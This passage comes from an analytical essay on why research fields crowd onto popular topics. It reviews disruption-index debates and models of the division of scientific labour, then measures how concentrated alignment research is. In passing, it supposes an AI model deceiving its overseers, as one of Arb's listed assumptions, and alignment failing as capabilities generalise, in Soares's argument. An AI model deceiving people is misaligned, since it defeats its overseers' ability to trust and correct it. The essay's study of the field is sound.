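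*Nature* published a version of this criticism in August 2026, together with a reply. The criticism's title now says only that errors in the data "can partially drive" the decline. But the critics still say that correcting the errors removes almost all of it, according to a statement from VUB, the Brussels university where most of them work.

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, a longer version of the reply, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) left out every paper without references and still found that the average paper's disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also found that about a fifth of the critics' sample wasn't research. That fifth included editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides, which don't need references.

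Both sides may be describing the same small change, which can look nearly flat on a graph of scores but steep on a graph of percentiles. Most papers score very close to zero, so a slight change in score can move a paper past many others. In the critics' statistical model, the average score fell by 0.082 on a scale two units long. Park and colleagues calculate that a change of that size would lift a median paper to the 93rd percentile.

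*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) raises a different problem, which would remain even in a perfect database. Reference lists have grown. The average *Nature* article had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. A longer list gives later papers more chances to cite something on it, so $R$ grows and pushes the score towards zero. Suppose 12 papers cite only a new paper, 8 cite both it and its references, and 80 cite only its references. The score is (12 − 8)/100, or 0.04. If 180 papers cite only its references, the score falls to 4/200, or 0.02, even though later papers cite the new paper just as before.

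In the table above, Chu and Evans count a paper as highly disruptive if it scores at least 0.0256, so the paper in the example would pass in the first case and fail in the second. Fields were mostly smaller in earlier decades, when reference lists were shorter and more references were missing from the databases, so both problems would make small fields look more disruptive than they were. The fall from 49% to 13% in the "more disruptive than not" column is somewhat more reliable, because a change in $R$ can't turn a positive score negative. But longer reference lists also raise $B$, which can change the sign.

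A comparison of countries gives another reason to distrust high disruption scores in small fields. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reanalysed data from a study that linked disruption to younger researchers. Iraq and Nigeria had the highest shares of papers with positive scores, at 57.5% and 56%, compared with 26.9% for China. The ten countries with the highest shares averaged 1,836 papers each, and the ten with the lowest averaged 27,196. Larrègue and Gingras think the index may reflect the citing habits of small or poorly funded research communities. A small community of alignment researchers who mostly cite each other could score well for the same reason, without being especially original.

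The disruption index may also measure something narrower than originality. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, conclude that it captures whether a paper displaces its most cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles. A paper can open a new direction without displacing earlier work.

Counting studies doesn't settle whether innovation has become less disruptive. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which found a decline, including some that didn't use citations. But all three people who wrote the 2023 paper also worked on this one, and many of the studies apply closely related scores to the same few databases. Several of the exceptions come from young or fast-changing areas. One study found that AI papers became more disruptive after 2014, and another found the same after 2010 for economics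 papers that used machine learning. Both results are what we would expect if young fields have an advantage. However, a study of AI patents found a decline in nearly every category over the past two decades.

Changes in the lists of most cited papers are measured without the disruption score, so they are the better evidence that researchers in large fields keep citing the same papers.

### From genes and citations to alignment ideas

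The papers researchers cite can be a poor guide to what they have tested. Every year since 1982, the most cited paper in molecular biology has been a 1976 paper that describes a way to measure the amount of protein in a sample. Chu and Evans accept that the field has advanced considerably since then. Biologists were using the same method to explore new questions. In a small field, the most cited papers could change every year while everyone worked on the same topic, because each new paper on it replaced the last.

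Alignment could also be counted either as a small field or as part of a large one. About a thousand alignment papers a year appear at the main conferences, which puts alignment at the small end of the range that Chu and Evans studied. But those papers compete for readers and reviewers with the rest of machine learning, and the same conferences publish about 12,000 papers a year in total. Chu and Evans had no good way to study specialities within their subjects, and they concede that progress might now happen at that level. Researchers in a young speciality inside a large field could be as free as those in a small field, or they could work much like everyone else in the large one.

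The evidence from genes is closer to what an alignment researcher wants to know, because it is about topics rather than citations. It is evidence against explaining gaps by a field's small size. Biology has had far more people and time than alignment, and its researchers had a list of what they were missing, yet more than a quarter of genes still had no full publication. Alignment could easily have similar gaps even with a hundred times as many researchers.

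The same evidence helps a newcomer whose idea nobody has tried. Even in a field where thousands of people could have studied a neglected gene, the neglect was only moderate evidence that the gene wasn't worth studying. Neglect by a smaller field is usually weaker evidence.

Genes differ from ideas in ways that limit both conclusions. Once a gene has been discovered, anyone can look it up, but nobody can look up an alignment idea that no one has had, so ideas are probably easier to miss. The number of genes is also fixed, and nearly all of them do something in the body. Most possible alignment ideas may be useless, so leaving a quarter of them untried could be a much smaller loss than leaving a quarter of genes unstudied.

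## Why researchers choose the same topics

Even after biologists had a list of nearly every human gene, they kept studying the ones they already knew. Researchers can crowd into the same topics like this even when each of them chooses sensibly. The main theories of this crowding disagree about whether it should be greater in small fields than in large ones, and about whether it is a mistake in young fields.

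### Rewards for being right and rewards for being first

The simplest theory comes from the philosophy of science. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined a community of chemists who all want to find the structure of the same molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can build toy models and guess. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives an individual the better chance, so they all use it, and they will never find the structure if only guesswork can reveal it.

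Suppose that when $n$ people use method $i$, its chance of success is

$$p_i\left(1-e^{-kn}\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the method's highest possible chance of success, however many people work on it, and $k$ sets how quickly the chance of success rises towards $p_i$ as more people join. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that at most one method can succeed, so the chance that either succeeds is the sum of their two chances.

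Suppose there are ten chemists, with $p_1=0.6$ for crystallography, $p_2=0.3$ for guesswork and $k=0.5$. A chemist working alone has a 24% chance of success with crystallography and 12% with guesswork. If all ten choose crystallography, the community's chance is 60%. If four of them switch to guesswork, that chance rises to 83%, because those four were adding less than three percentage points to crystallography's chance of success.

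Kitcher shows that ambition can fix much of this. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to get it. If all ten chemists use crystallography, each has a 6% chance of the prize, while one who switched to guesswork would have a 12% chance. Chemists keep switching until seven remain on crystallography. The community then has an 81% chance of making the discovery, nearly as high as under the best possible division. More generally, if $k$ is large and the methods' prospects are fairly close, the share of prize-seekers using the first method settles near $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$.

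This can fail if a method needs a critical mass. Suppose a method needs four people to reach its full chance of success, and one person gets it only about a sixth of the way there (Kitcher uses an S-shaped curve of this kind). A chemist who leaves the other nine now has less than a 5% chance of the prize, so staying is better. If two leave together, each has a 7.5% chance. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors who can move their students with them might therefore make a community more flexible.

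Kitcher's model assumes that prize-seekers know how promising each method is and how many colleagues are using it, but real researchers can only guess. The University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor*, which describes work by the philosophers Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon, reports that slightly weakening two key assumptions makes the model behave quite differently. Kitcher also assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. In alignment it is often unclear whether a method has worked, so researchers may compete for their colleagues' approval instead, which gives them less reason to leave a popular topic.

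Competition for credit can also leave too many people on the most important problem. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren analysed this in 2011 with a model in which researchers choose among problems of different importance and difficulty and share the credit with others who solve the same one. Suppose two researchers can each work on problem A, worth 10, or problem B, worth 6, and each has an even chance of solving whichever they choose. If both work on A, the chance that at least one solves it is three quarters, so their expected total is 7.5, or 3.75 each. If one moves to B, the total rises to 8, but the one who moves expects only 3, so both stay on A.

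The community could fix this by giving 8 units of credit for solving B, although B is worth only 6. A researcher who moved to B could then expect 4 units, so one of the two would move. Kleinberg and Oren showed that giving credit out of proportion to a problem's importance can produce the best division of effort. But someone has to know how much extra credit to give, and overrating the wrong problem would make the division worse.

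### Why researchers play it safe

A researcher who knows of a promising neglected direction may still avoid it for fear of having nothing to show at the end. In *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, Gross and Bergstrom (2024) attribute this caution to the scientific community seeing what researchers publish but not how hard they work or how risky their projects are. When a project fails, the community can't tell whether the researcher took a risk or hardly worked. If it rewarded failure as much as success, researchers would have no reason to make an effort. So it gives more to researchers who publish, which makes risky projects less attractive.

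In Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example, a project of risk $r$ has that chance of failing even if the researcher works as hard as possible. Successful projects are worth $r$ on average, so the riskier ones are worth more when they succeed. With effort $e$ between 0 and 1, the expected output is

$$e\,r(1-r)$$

Output is highest, at 0.25, when researchers work at full effort and choose projects with a 50% risk of failure. But researchers dislike hard work and uncertain rewards. Under the reward system that suits them best, they choose safer projects, work less hard and produce about 0.203, or 19% less. A planner who cared mainly about output could reach 0.25 by rewarding major discoveries much more, but researchers would be worse off because their rewards would depend so much on luck.

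The conflict disappears if the community can see effort, even if it can't see risk. It can then give the same reward to everyone who works hard enough, whatever they find, so nobody has a reason to avoid a risky project.

Gross and Bergstrom prove their result only for cases where effort changes the chance of publishing but not the publication's value. They expect it to hold more widely, and a second numerical example supports this. They also assume that all researchers are alike and that each does a single project, whereas real researchers can combine a risky project with several safe ones.

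A cautious researcher could still avoid crowded topics, for example by running a routine experiment on a neglected gene, and an ambitious attempt to overturn a popular theory could be very risky. The model therefore explains crowding only to the extent that popular topics are safer. They probably often are, since reviewers know what a good result looks like and the methods already work.

### When everyone hears the same results

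A whole field can also drop a good idea because of bad luck in the first few tests. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, simulated scientists who repeatedly choose whichever option currently looks better, based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.

Suppose everyone knows that an established method works half the time, but nobody knows yet that a new one works 60% of the time. A laboratory that tries the new method ten times has a 17% chance of succeeding fewer than five times. If everyone hears about such a result and goes back to the old method, nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If only a few colleagues hear, somebody else may continue with the new method and discover that it is better. Zollman found that a community is sometimes more reliable when its members know less about each other's results,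 though it then takes longer to reach the right answer.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor showed in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* that the benefit of fewer connections depends on the numbers used in the simulation, so it would be rash to tell researchers to stop talking to each other on this basis. The example suggests why. If ten laboratories each try the new method ten times and pool their results, the chance that it succeeds in fewer than half of the hundred trials is under 2%. Bad luck is mainly a danger when few people have tested an idea, each has run only a few tests, and the better option is only slightly better. In a later review, Zollman (2025) concluded that the structure of a network has no simple relationship to what its members come to believe.

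Experiments with people have also had mixed results. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* reports an experiment in a data science competition, where groups in which information spread slowly kept exploring a wider range of solutions and ended up with better ones. But Wu, Li and Evans (2018), in *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction*, describe an earlier experiment in which 733 programmers competed to write software for analysing genetic sequences. The programmers who could see each other's intermediate results tried fewer approaches but did better. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the problem being relatively simple. They expect that sharing could do harm on complex problems, where early success is a poorer guide to what will eventually work.

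Researchers also differ in how they respond to what others have done. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) modelled a topic as a landscape in which each place is a research approach and its height is the significance of what scientists would find there. The scientists learn the landscape only by exploring it. Some ignore what others have found, followers prefer approaches that others have already tried, and mavericks avoid those approaches. In the simulations, mavericks did much better than followers, and adding a few mavericks to a population of followers helped the followers too.

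In 2015 the philosophers Jason McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson identified errors behind Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusions. They argued that deliberately looking for novel approaches isn't necessarily the best way to search, and that Weisberg and Muldoon hadn't shown with their model that mixing strategies helps.

The simulation by Devezer and colleagues also supports having at least some mavericks. A population with equal numbers of every type of scientist quickly found the true theory among 14 candidates, so mavericks didn't have to be the majority.

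### Whether early crowding is a mistake

Crowding may be useful for a while if it happens because researchers start with the most promising topics. The best evidence on this comes from biomedicine, where Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, used millions of articles to compare the topics scientists chose with the choices that would have uncovered the same knowledge fastest.

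The researchers represented knowledge as a network of molecules, linking two molecules if they appeared in the same document. A study could add a new link or repeat an old one, and a new link could join molecules that were already close in the network or far apart. According to Ball, in *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*, the articles dated from 1976 to 2010, and five parameters described how scientists chose what to study, including how strongly they preferred molecules that already had many links.

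Rzhetsky and colleagues then used a supercomputer to test thousands of other strategies. They judged each strategy by how many experiments it needed to find a given share of the links in the present network. Real scientists mostly stayed near well-known molecules and increasingly preferred them over the years. The most efficient strategies instead involved more risk and more distant connections as the field matured. The scientists' caution slowed discovery most in mature fields, where publishing failed experiments would also have saved much repeated work.

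UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) reports on a companion study, which found that scientists were six times as likely to repeat a known link as to create a new one. That ratio stayed stable for 25 years, although the number of possible new links grew enormously. Papers with new links received more citations on average, but their success varied more, and the researchers concluded that the additional rewards didn't make up for the risk.

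The cautious strategy seems to work well in young fields. Rzhetsky told UChicago Medicine that concentrating on a small part of the network "works for new fields", because many experiments there have a good chance of finding something. James Evans, who worked on the same study, agrees. Wu and colleagues (2018) describe the typical strategy as efficient for the initial exploration of an area. Popular molecules are a good choice when scientists have tested few of them. Later, scientists have already tested many of the remaining combinations without success, but because failures usually go unpublished, others keep testing them.

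Popular combinations can become a worse choice than obscure ones once researchers have tested them. Suppose there are 100 popular combinations, of which 20% work, and 1,000 obscure ones, of which 5% work. At first, a popular combination is four times as likely to work. But suppose researchers test every popular combination and publish the 20 successes but not the 80 failures. A newcomer who picks one of those 80 has no chance of success but may still believe the chance is 20%, while an obscure combination still has a 5% chance.

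Some of the crowding in alignment could therefore be sensible, in which case many directions are neglected because researchers have rightly started elsewhere. But a field's age in years doesn't show whether it has passed the turning point, which depends on how much researchers have already tested the popular directions. In the earlier example, 80% of a small field's tests went to 100 popular directions, which received about 14 tests each. A field like that could be young on average and still have mature popular topics.

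The evidence that early caution is efficient is also biased towards caution, because Rzhetsky and colleagues measured how quickly each strategy would find links that scientists had already found. They did not count any missed links that a bold strategy might have found, so they may have overstated the efficiency of caution in both young and old fields. Ball points out that the network also omits valuable work that adds no link, such as explaining how a known drug acts. In alignment, a better explanation of a familiar failure could easily be worth more than another pairing of a method with a model.

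Caution can continue to benefit individual researchers after it has stopped benefiting their field. Wu and colleagues note that even in mature areas, a popular molecule was more likely than a neglected one to be useful in a new context. The field would have learned more if some scientists had studied neglected molecules anyway, but the lower odds gave each scientist a reason to leave them to others.

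### What smallness does

If researchers ignore each other and all pick the likeliest method, as Kitcher's first chemists do, they will crowd whether there are two of them or two thousand. The size of the group changes how much the crowding costs. This table uses the same chances as the earlier example of crystallography and guesswork:

| Chemists | Success if all use crystallography | Best division | Division if they compete for the prize |
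|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 38% | 2 and 0 (38%) | 2 and 0 (38%) |
| 5 | 55% | 3 and 2 (66%) | 4 and 1 (64%) |
| 10 | 60% | 6 and 4 (83%) | 7 and 3 (81%) |
| 20 | 60% | 11 and 9 (89%) | 14 and 6 (88%) |

Twenty chemists lose 29 percentage points by crowding into the better method, but two lose nothing, because they are right to put all their effort there. A very small field can therefore leave a good second method untried without anyone having chosen badly, and that method becomes worth trying as soon as more people join the field.

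Competition also spreads people out more in a larger group. In the example with problems A and B, two researchers both stay on A. With three researchers on A, each expects about 2.9 units of credit, so one of them would gain slightly by moving to B, even without an offer of extra credit. In these models, competition drives people away from the favourite, contrary to the claim sometimes made that a small field has less crowding because it has less competition.

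Kitcher reached the opposite conclusion for methods that need a critical mass, warning that a community could get stuck on one method if it was too large. He concluded this because the critical mass in his formula grows with the community. If four people were enough regardless of the field's size, then in the example with ten chemists, one of them would benefit from switching methods as soon as the field had 13. Growth makes the problem worse only if projects in larger fields also need larger teams, which may be true of experiments on the biggest AI models but is hardly true of theory.

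A field's small size can both reduce and increase the fear of failure. Gross and Bergstrom assume a community large enough for good and bad luck to even out, and too dispersed to observe how hard its members work. In a small field, a funder may know most of the researchers personally and can see that a failed project was an honest attempt, so there is less need to punish failure. But luck is less likely to even out across a small number of projects. A funder with five independent projects, each with an even chance of success, has about a 3% chance that all of them fail, and may prefer safer projects so that it has some results to show.

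The turning point in Rzhetsky and colleagues' study depends on how much scientists have already tested, so the number of scientists affects only how soon the field reaches it. A field a tenth of the size with the same habits would take ten times as long to exhaust its popular topics.

These models leave out institutions that often shape a small field, such as funding and mentorship. Suppose each funder has an independent 10% chance of being willing to support a certain unfashionable idea. The chance that at least one is willing is 27% with three funders and 96% with thirty. But if all thirty ask the same few experts for advice, the chance might be no higher than with three. Mentors can have a similar effect. If ten mentors assign a total of a hundred newcomers to their own projects, the field grows by a hundred people without gaining any new topics.

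When a field has only a few funders, they can also reduce crowding if they want to. A single funder paying all ten of Kitcher's chemists could ask four of them to try guesswork, while ten separate funders who each wanted the method most likely to succeed might all pay for crystallography.

Outsiders may find it easier to get attention in a small field. Chu and Evans found that papers in small fields could gradually gain a large following, which almost never happened in the largest fields. A newcomer to a field of a few hundred people can also ask the leading researchers directly what they think of an idea, but newcomers who all ask the same researchers will get the same answer.

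Evidence from biomedicine suggests that researchers crowd onto the same topics more as their field grows. Wu and colleagues report that scientists made more conservative choices as their fields became larger and more densely connected. Those fields were also getting older, so the finding doesn't isolate the effect of size. In physics, Wu and colleagues found that denser collaboration between universities narrowed the range of topics, and that this effect was stronger than the tendency of shared topics to bring collaborators together.

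The density of connections between researchers may be more useful to look at than the size of the field. A field of 200 people who read the same forum and go to the same workshops can be much more densely connected than a field of 20,000 divided into groups that rarely meet. Small fields would then be prone to some of the crowding into the same topics usually found in large ones.

Dense connections between researchers can also make an idea look better tested than it is. Evans and two colleagues compared 51,292 published claims about how drugs affect genes with the results of a very large automated experiment. Claims were much less likely to hold up if they came from a community in which a few scientists had collaborated on several of the papers. Those scientists had used the same methods and relied on the same earlier literature, so their papers were not independent tests. If a newcomer to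 alignment finds five discouraging reports on an idea, all from one group of collaborators, the five together may provide little more evidence than a single report.

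## How concentrated alignment research is

One way to find out whether alignment researchers crowd as much as biologists do is to sort their papers by topic. The makers of the conference dataset described earlier had an AI model put each of its 2,328 safety papers, from 2019 to 2026, into one of 17 topics:

| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training (training models to behave as intended) | 457 | 20% |
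| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs built to fool a model) | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find their failures) | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards (filters and other defences around a model) | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks people can't easily check) | 164 | 7% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 2% |
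| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1% |
| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of agents and their goals) | 27 | 1% |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1% |
| Control (getting safe work out of a model that may be hostile) | 9 | 0.4% |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 0.3% |
| Model organisms (models given a flaw on purpose, for study) | 5 | 0.2% |
| Biorisk | 3 | 0.1% |
| AI welfare | 2 | 0.1% |

The three largest of the 17 topics contain 61% of the papers, and the six largest contain 89%. Two papers picked at random have about a 16% chance of being on the same topic, roughly the same as if the papers were split evenly among six topics.

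This figure depends heavily on how the dataset divides topics, which range from a whole area of research (interpretability) to a single technique (model organisms). Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) divides interpretability into 14 agendas. If the 657 interpretability papers were spread evenly over those 14, each would have about 47, close to the number for multi-agent safety, and the field would look as if it had eleven equal topics rather than six. The dataset also assigns each paper only one topic, so a paper that uses a model organism to study deception may count only under deception.

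### How the mix has changed

Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, though there were only 105 safety papers in those three years. Interpretability overtook it in 2023, when papers on monitoring, scheming and dangerous capabilities also began to appear after being almost absent. The number of adversarial robustness papers didn't fall afterwards. At least 184 of the 298 must date from 2023 or later, even if every earlier safety paper was about adversarial robustness.

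Preprints show the same rise in interpretability. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a forum post covering the field's history from 2005 to June 2026, counts about 34 preprints on mechanistic interpretability and closely related methods in 2020, 69 in 2021 and 657 in 2025 (by coincidence, also the conference total for all years). Preprints on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. The method had become a standard way to train commercial models, so many of those papers probably have little to do with safety.

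Theory also lost most of its share of the events the post lists, such as publications and new organisations, because other work grew so much. Philosophical foundations and strategy made up six of the nine events (67%) for 2005 to 2013, and about five of the 82 (6%) for 2024 to 2026. The comparison is loose, since the post covers recent years in far more detail.

New organisations don't always work on new topics. The post lists 24 organisations founded in 2024, more than in any other year, and names six interpretability groups among the recent ones. Others chose less crowded subjects. Softmax, for example, works on alignment between many agents.

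### Work outside the conferences

The conference dataset leaves out preprints, company reports and forum posts, so it undercounts some topics more than others. Control has nine conference papers in eight years, but Arb Research lists 22 pieces of work on it from one year. Much of the safety work OpenAI publishes is in system cards, the reports it releases with its models, which would not count as conference papers.

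Arb, a research consultancy, also estimated how many full-time equivalents work on most of the agendas in its review, which covers the year to November 2025. Some of the estimates are:

| Agenda | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---:|
| Iterative alignment (adjusting models by their outputs) | over 500 |
| Reverse engineering of models | 100–200 |
| Capability evaluations | over 100 |
| Red-teaming | over 100 |
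| Sparse coding (splitting a model's activity into interpretable parts) | 50–100 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring (reading a model's written reasoning) | 10–100 |
| Control | 5–50 |
| Natural abstractions (a theory of how minds form concepts) | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of aligned agents) | 3 |

Arb gives no figure for agent foundations. Its estimates for the eight other theory agendas add up to between 14 and 73 people, while those for the 14 interpretability agendas add up to between 384 and 934. Interpretability has about 27 times as many people as these theory agendas by the low estimates and about 13 times as many by the high ones. It also has 24 times as many conference papers as agent foundations. Control and evaluations seem much less neglected when work outside the conferences is included, but theory is still tiny.

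These sums count some people more than once, because Arb lists the same researchers under several agendas. The low estimates for interpretability and iterative alignment alone add up to nearly 900 people, while *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* reports only about 600 technical staff in the whole field. Arb's figure for iterative alignment also includes the teams at AI companies that turn a trained model into a product, and many of their members may not consider themselves safety researchers.

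The individual estimates are rough too. Arb's team spent about two hours on each entry and says its members specialize in almost none of the subjects. In 2024 the leader of a small agent foundations group listed as having 1 to 10 people said the average for the year was 2. A reader of the 2025 review found that all three papers listed for AE Studio had invented titles, which Arb has since corrected. Readers can't check head counts by following a link, as they can with titles.

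### Whether funders cause the concentration

Alignment has had one dominant donor for most of its history, so that donor's preferences are an obvious possible cause of the field's concentration. In the conference dataset, 120 papers credit Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), while only 10 credit the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund.

But 120 papers are too few to explain the concentration. Even if all of them were on the six largest topics, those topics would still hold 1,941 of the other 2,208 papers, or 88% instead of 89%. The wider safety community doesn't explain it either. The dataset links about 600 papers to a safety organisation or funder on its list. If all 600 were on the six largest topics, about 85% of the remaining papers would be too. Researchers with no visible tie to the safety community have therefore also concentrated on these topics.

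A donor can influence researchers who never acknowledge it, for example by paying for the fellowships and workshops where they choose their first project. Field-building received about $326 million of the roughly $764 million in individual grants listed in *A genealogy of AI safety*, more than any research topic. Interpretability is the most popular topic, but grants labelled "interpretability" total only about $1 million. Those grants can't have drawn most interpretability researchers to the topic, because AI companies pay many of them directly and others work at organisations with general funding.

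Open Philanthropy also seems to have tried to spread its money. Arb Research lists it as a funder of both sparse coding, which nearly every funder supports, and the learning-theoretic agenda, which has three people working on it. In 2025, Open Philanthropy offered $40 million for work in 21 research areas.

Funding is a better explanation for the size of the smallest theory agendas. Companies have little commercial reason to pay for them, and an agenda with four people can lose half its staff when one grant ends. According to the *Genealogy* post, donors lost confidence in abstract theory around 2020 and 2021, when large neural networks looked like the likely route to powerful AI. The donors may have been right about that, but a researcher who finds that no one is working on such an agenda should check whether people left because the ideas failed or because the funding ended.

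### What newcomers from machine learning bring

The share of safety papers with a link to a listed safety organisation or funder fell from 56% (five of nine) in 2019 to 16% (150 of 954) in 2026, as people from outside the original community joined. Under ETO's much broader definition of safety research, the largest producers are Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and Tsinghua University is fifth.

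Outsiders have so far mostly joined topics that suit machine learning conferences, though more of them could still bring more variety. Red-teaming researchers can measure how often an attack works and compare the result with earlier attacks, while someone working on agent foundations may spend a year trying to define a concept, with no shared test to measure the work against. If the next 1,000 papers follow the mix so far, about 12 will be on agent foundations and one on AI welfare.

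Outsiders also bring methods that few people in the original community know. For example, Arb lists a paper by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues under corrigibility, the study of how to build AI systems that accept correction. The paper is about removing backdoors from a model without having to detect them. A count of papers by topic treats it the same as another variation on a familiar attack, so research could have become more varied within each topic while the mix of topics barely changed.

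Different vocabulary makes this harder to see. Arb had to search for "steerability" as well as "alignment", because some academics prefer that word.

### What alignment researchers think of the balance

Alignment researchers seem to mostly agree with where the effort goes. In the 2024 survey by Berg and colleagues, they preferred evaluations and interpretability, followed by practical ways to change a model's behaviour (such as removing deception or editing the model), then getting AI to solve alignment, and then theory.

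A field can get stuck on a topic if most people privately doubt it but assume that everyone else believes in it. This doesn't seem to explain the crowding in evaluations and interpretability, because respondents also predicted each other's ratings of research accurately. They did make a similar mistake about forecasts, wrongly thinking their colleagues expected human-level AI within five years.

Respondents preferred popular topics but also thought that current research leaves gaps. These views are compatible, since someone can consider interpretability the best place for the next researcher and still think the field has missed a great deal. Respondents generally doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment, and more than 55% agreed that alignment should draw on more disciplines.

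Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability are popular because they offer quick, measurable and prestigious progress. The survey can't show whether they are right, because respondents rated directions from an earlier edition of the *Shallow review* and couldn't rate ideas that weren't on it. They also answered in early 2024, before most of the people now publishing on safety had entered the field.

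### The dispute over easy problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth compares alignment researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth had hoped the field would settle on a shared set of problems and methods and then progress much faster. He now calls that hope "basically dead", because the ideas that spread best were the ones that made for easy work.

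The case for this view starts from a problem that current work might miss. Nate Soares argues that an AI system's abilities may at some point suddenly extend to many new areas while its alignment does not. Methods that worked on weaker systems would then fail when people needed them most. Nobody can yet run an experiment on such a system, so researchers who work on the problem get little feedback and have little to publish. Those who switch to an easier problem get results, jobs and students. After a few years, most of the field could be working on easier problems, even if everyone had joined to work on the hard one.

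*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, which summarises a retrospective by the researcher Richard Ngo, adds another reason. Ngo thinks science advances by developing new concepts that fit together into a new way of seeing a subject. Alignment researchers had the beginnings of one, but more researchers adopted the concepts of machine learning. If this is right, thousands more experiments might not help much, because researchers would still be describing the results in the old terms.

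Like AE Studio, Wentworth has an interest in the outcome, because he works on natural abstractions, one of the smallest agendas in Arb's table.

Defenders of mainstream work reply that progress depends on feedback. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, itself very critical of the field, notes that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through crude tricks and intuition rather than sophisticated theory. The essay predicts the same for alignment and expresses scepticism about attempts to solve it with mathematical proofs. On this view, mainstream researchers can at least find out when they are wrong, while someone with an elegant theory of a system that doesn't exist could be wrong for twenty years without knowing it.

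One commenter on Wentworth's essay compared interpretability with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. When GPT-2 came out, nobody could tell whether it was a first step towards general AI or just an amusement. Interpretability could likewise turn out to be the approach that works, or a dead end.

Wentworth agreed that interpretability might be on the right track. This narrows the dispute, because more than a quarter of the conference papers are about interpretability. The commenter proposed four other useful lines of work: creating examples of alignment failures in today's models, studying how neural networks generalise, making reward models that stay reliable under heavy optimisation, and scalable oversight. Wentworth answered that all four, as people practise them, are basically useless for aligning AI much smarter than humans, except perhaps as propaganda for AI safety. Wentworth made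 one exception, for singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to how networks learn.

Another reader found this hard to understand in the case of oversight. Anyone who hopes to hand alignment research to AI systems will need a way to check their work, and would want to know how and why each method fails.

Another commenter thought that if Wentworth were right, it should be possible to convince other researchers that their agendas were doomed, but was fairly sure that this couldn't be done. The reply was that people who flinch from a hard problem can always find another excuse. The commenter conceded that this could explain why researchers can't be talked out of their *own* work. But a researcher who works on AI control has no such reason to defend interpretability, so the explanation is much weaker when researchers judge each other's agendas.

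Wentworth praised ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, in the essay as one of the few places where research was going in the right direction. One of ILIAD's organisers disagreed, replying that blanket dismissals of mainstream research seemed silly and that work on oversight and debate was vitally important.

The two sides also differ about what future AI will be like. Arb Research lists the assumptions behind iterative alignment, including that AI will develop fairly smoothly and that a model will find it hard to deceive people on its first attempt. It makes sense for most people to work on current models if those assumptions hold, but if they fail, a handful of theorists may be working on the most important part of the problem. Researchers can test some of these assumptions by developing a method on one generation of models and checking whether it still works, unchanged,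 on the next. Repeated success would favour the defenders, though it couldn't rule out a sudden break later.

### Telling rejection from oversight

Defenders of the present mix can also say that people tried some of the neglected agendas and failed. The best-known case is agent foundations, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) pioneered and promoted for years before moving from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* thought many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed when MIRI essentially declared defeat.

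One institute's failure is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Suppose a direction has a 10% chance of being good, and a competent team would succeed 30% of the time if it is good and never if it is poor. After one failure, the chance that the direction is good only falls to 7%. After five independent failures, it falls to 2%. A 30% success rate is probably too high for a problem as hard as alignment, and a lower rate would make each failure even less informative.

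Some research efforts fail without testing the idea behind them. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, written by the programme's organiser, describes gathering people to work on the hard part of alignment for up to five weeks, and attributes the poor result largely to fixable mistakes in running the programme. There was no shortage of interest, with 298 applicants, about half of whom had doctorates.

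If a research direction deserves its neglect, there should be better evidence of that than one institute's retreat or a badly run programme. For example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried sparse autoencoders, the main tool of sparse coding, on practical tasks, published the negative results and gave the work a lower priority. A newcomer can read what the team did and judge whether a new version would avoid the same problems. Theorists can leave this kind of record too, by publishing an objection that breaks an argument. Arb found that technical critiques are somewhat rare, but admits that it probably missed many. Its list of inactive work is very short and includes no reasons for the inactivity.

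A direction can also appear inactive because it succeeded. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists no event for reward modelling after 2017, but researchers continued the work as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A newcomer could mistake that gap for neglect, although the area is one of the busiest in machine learning.

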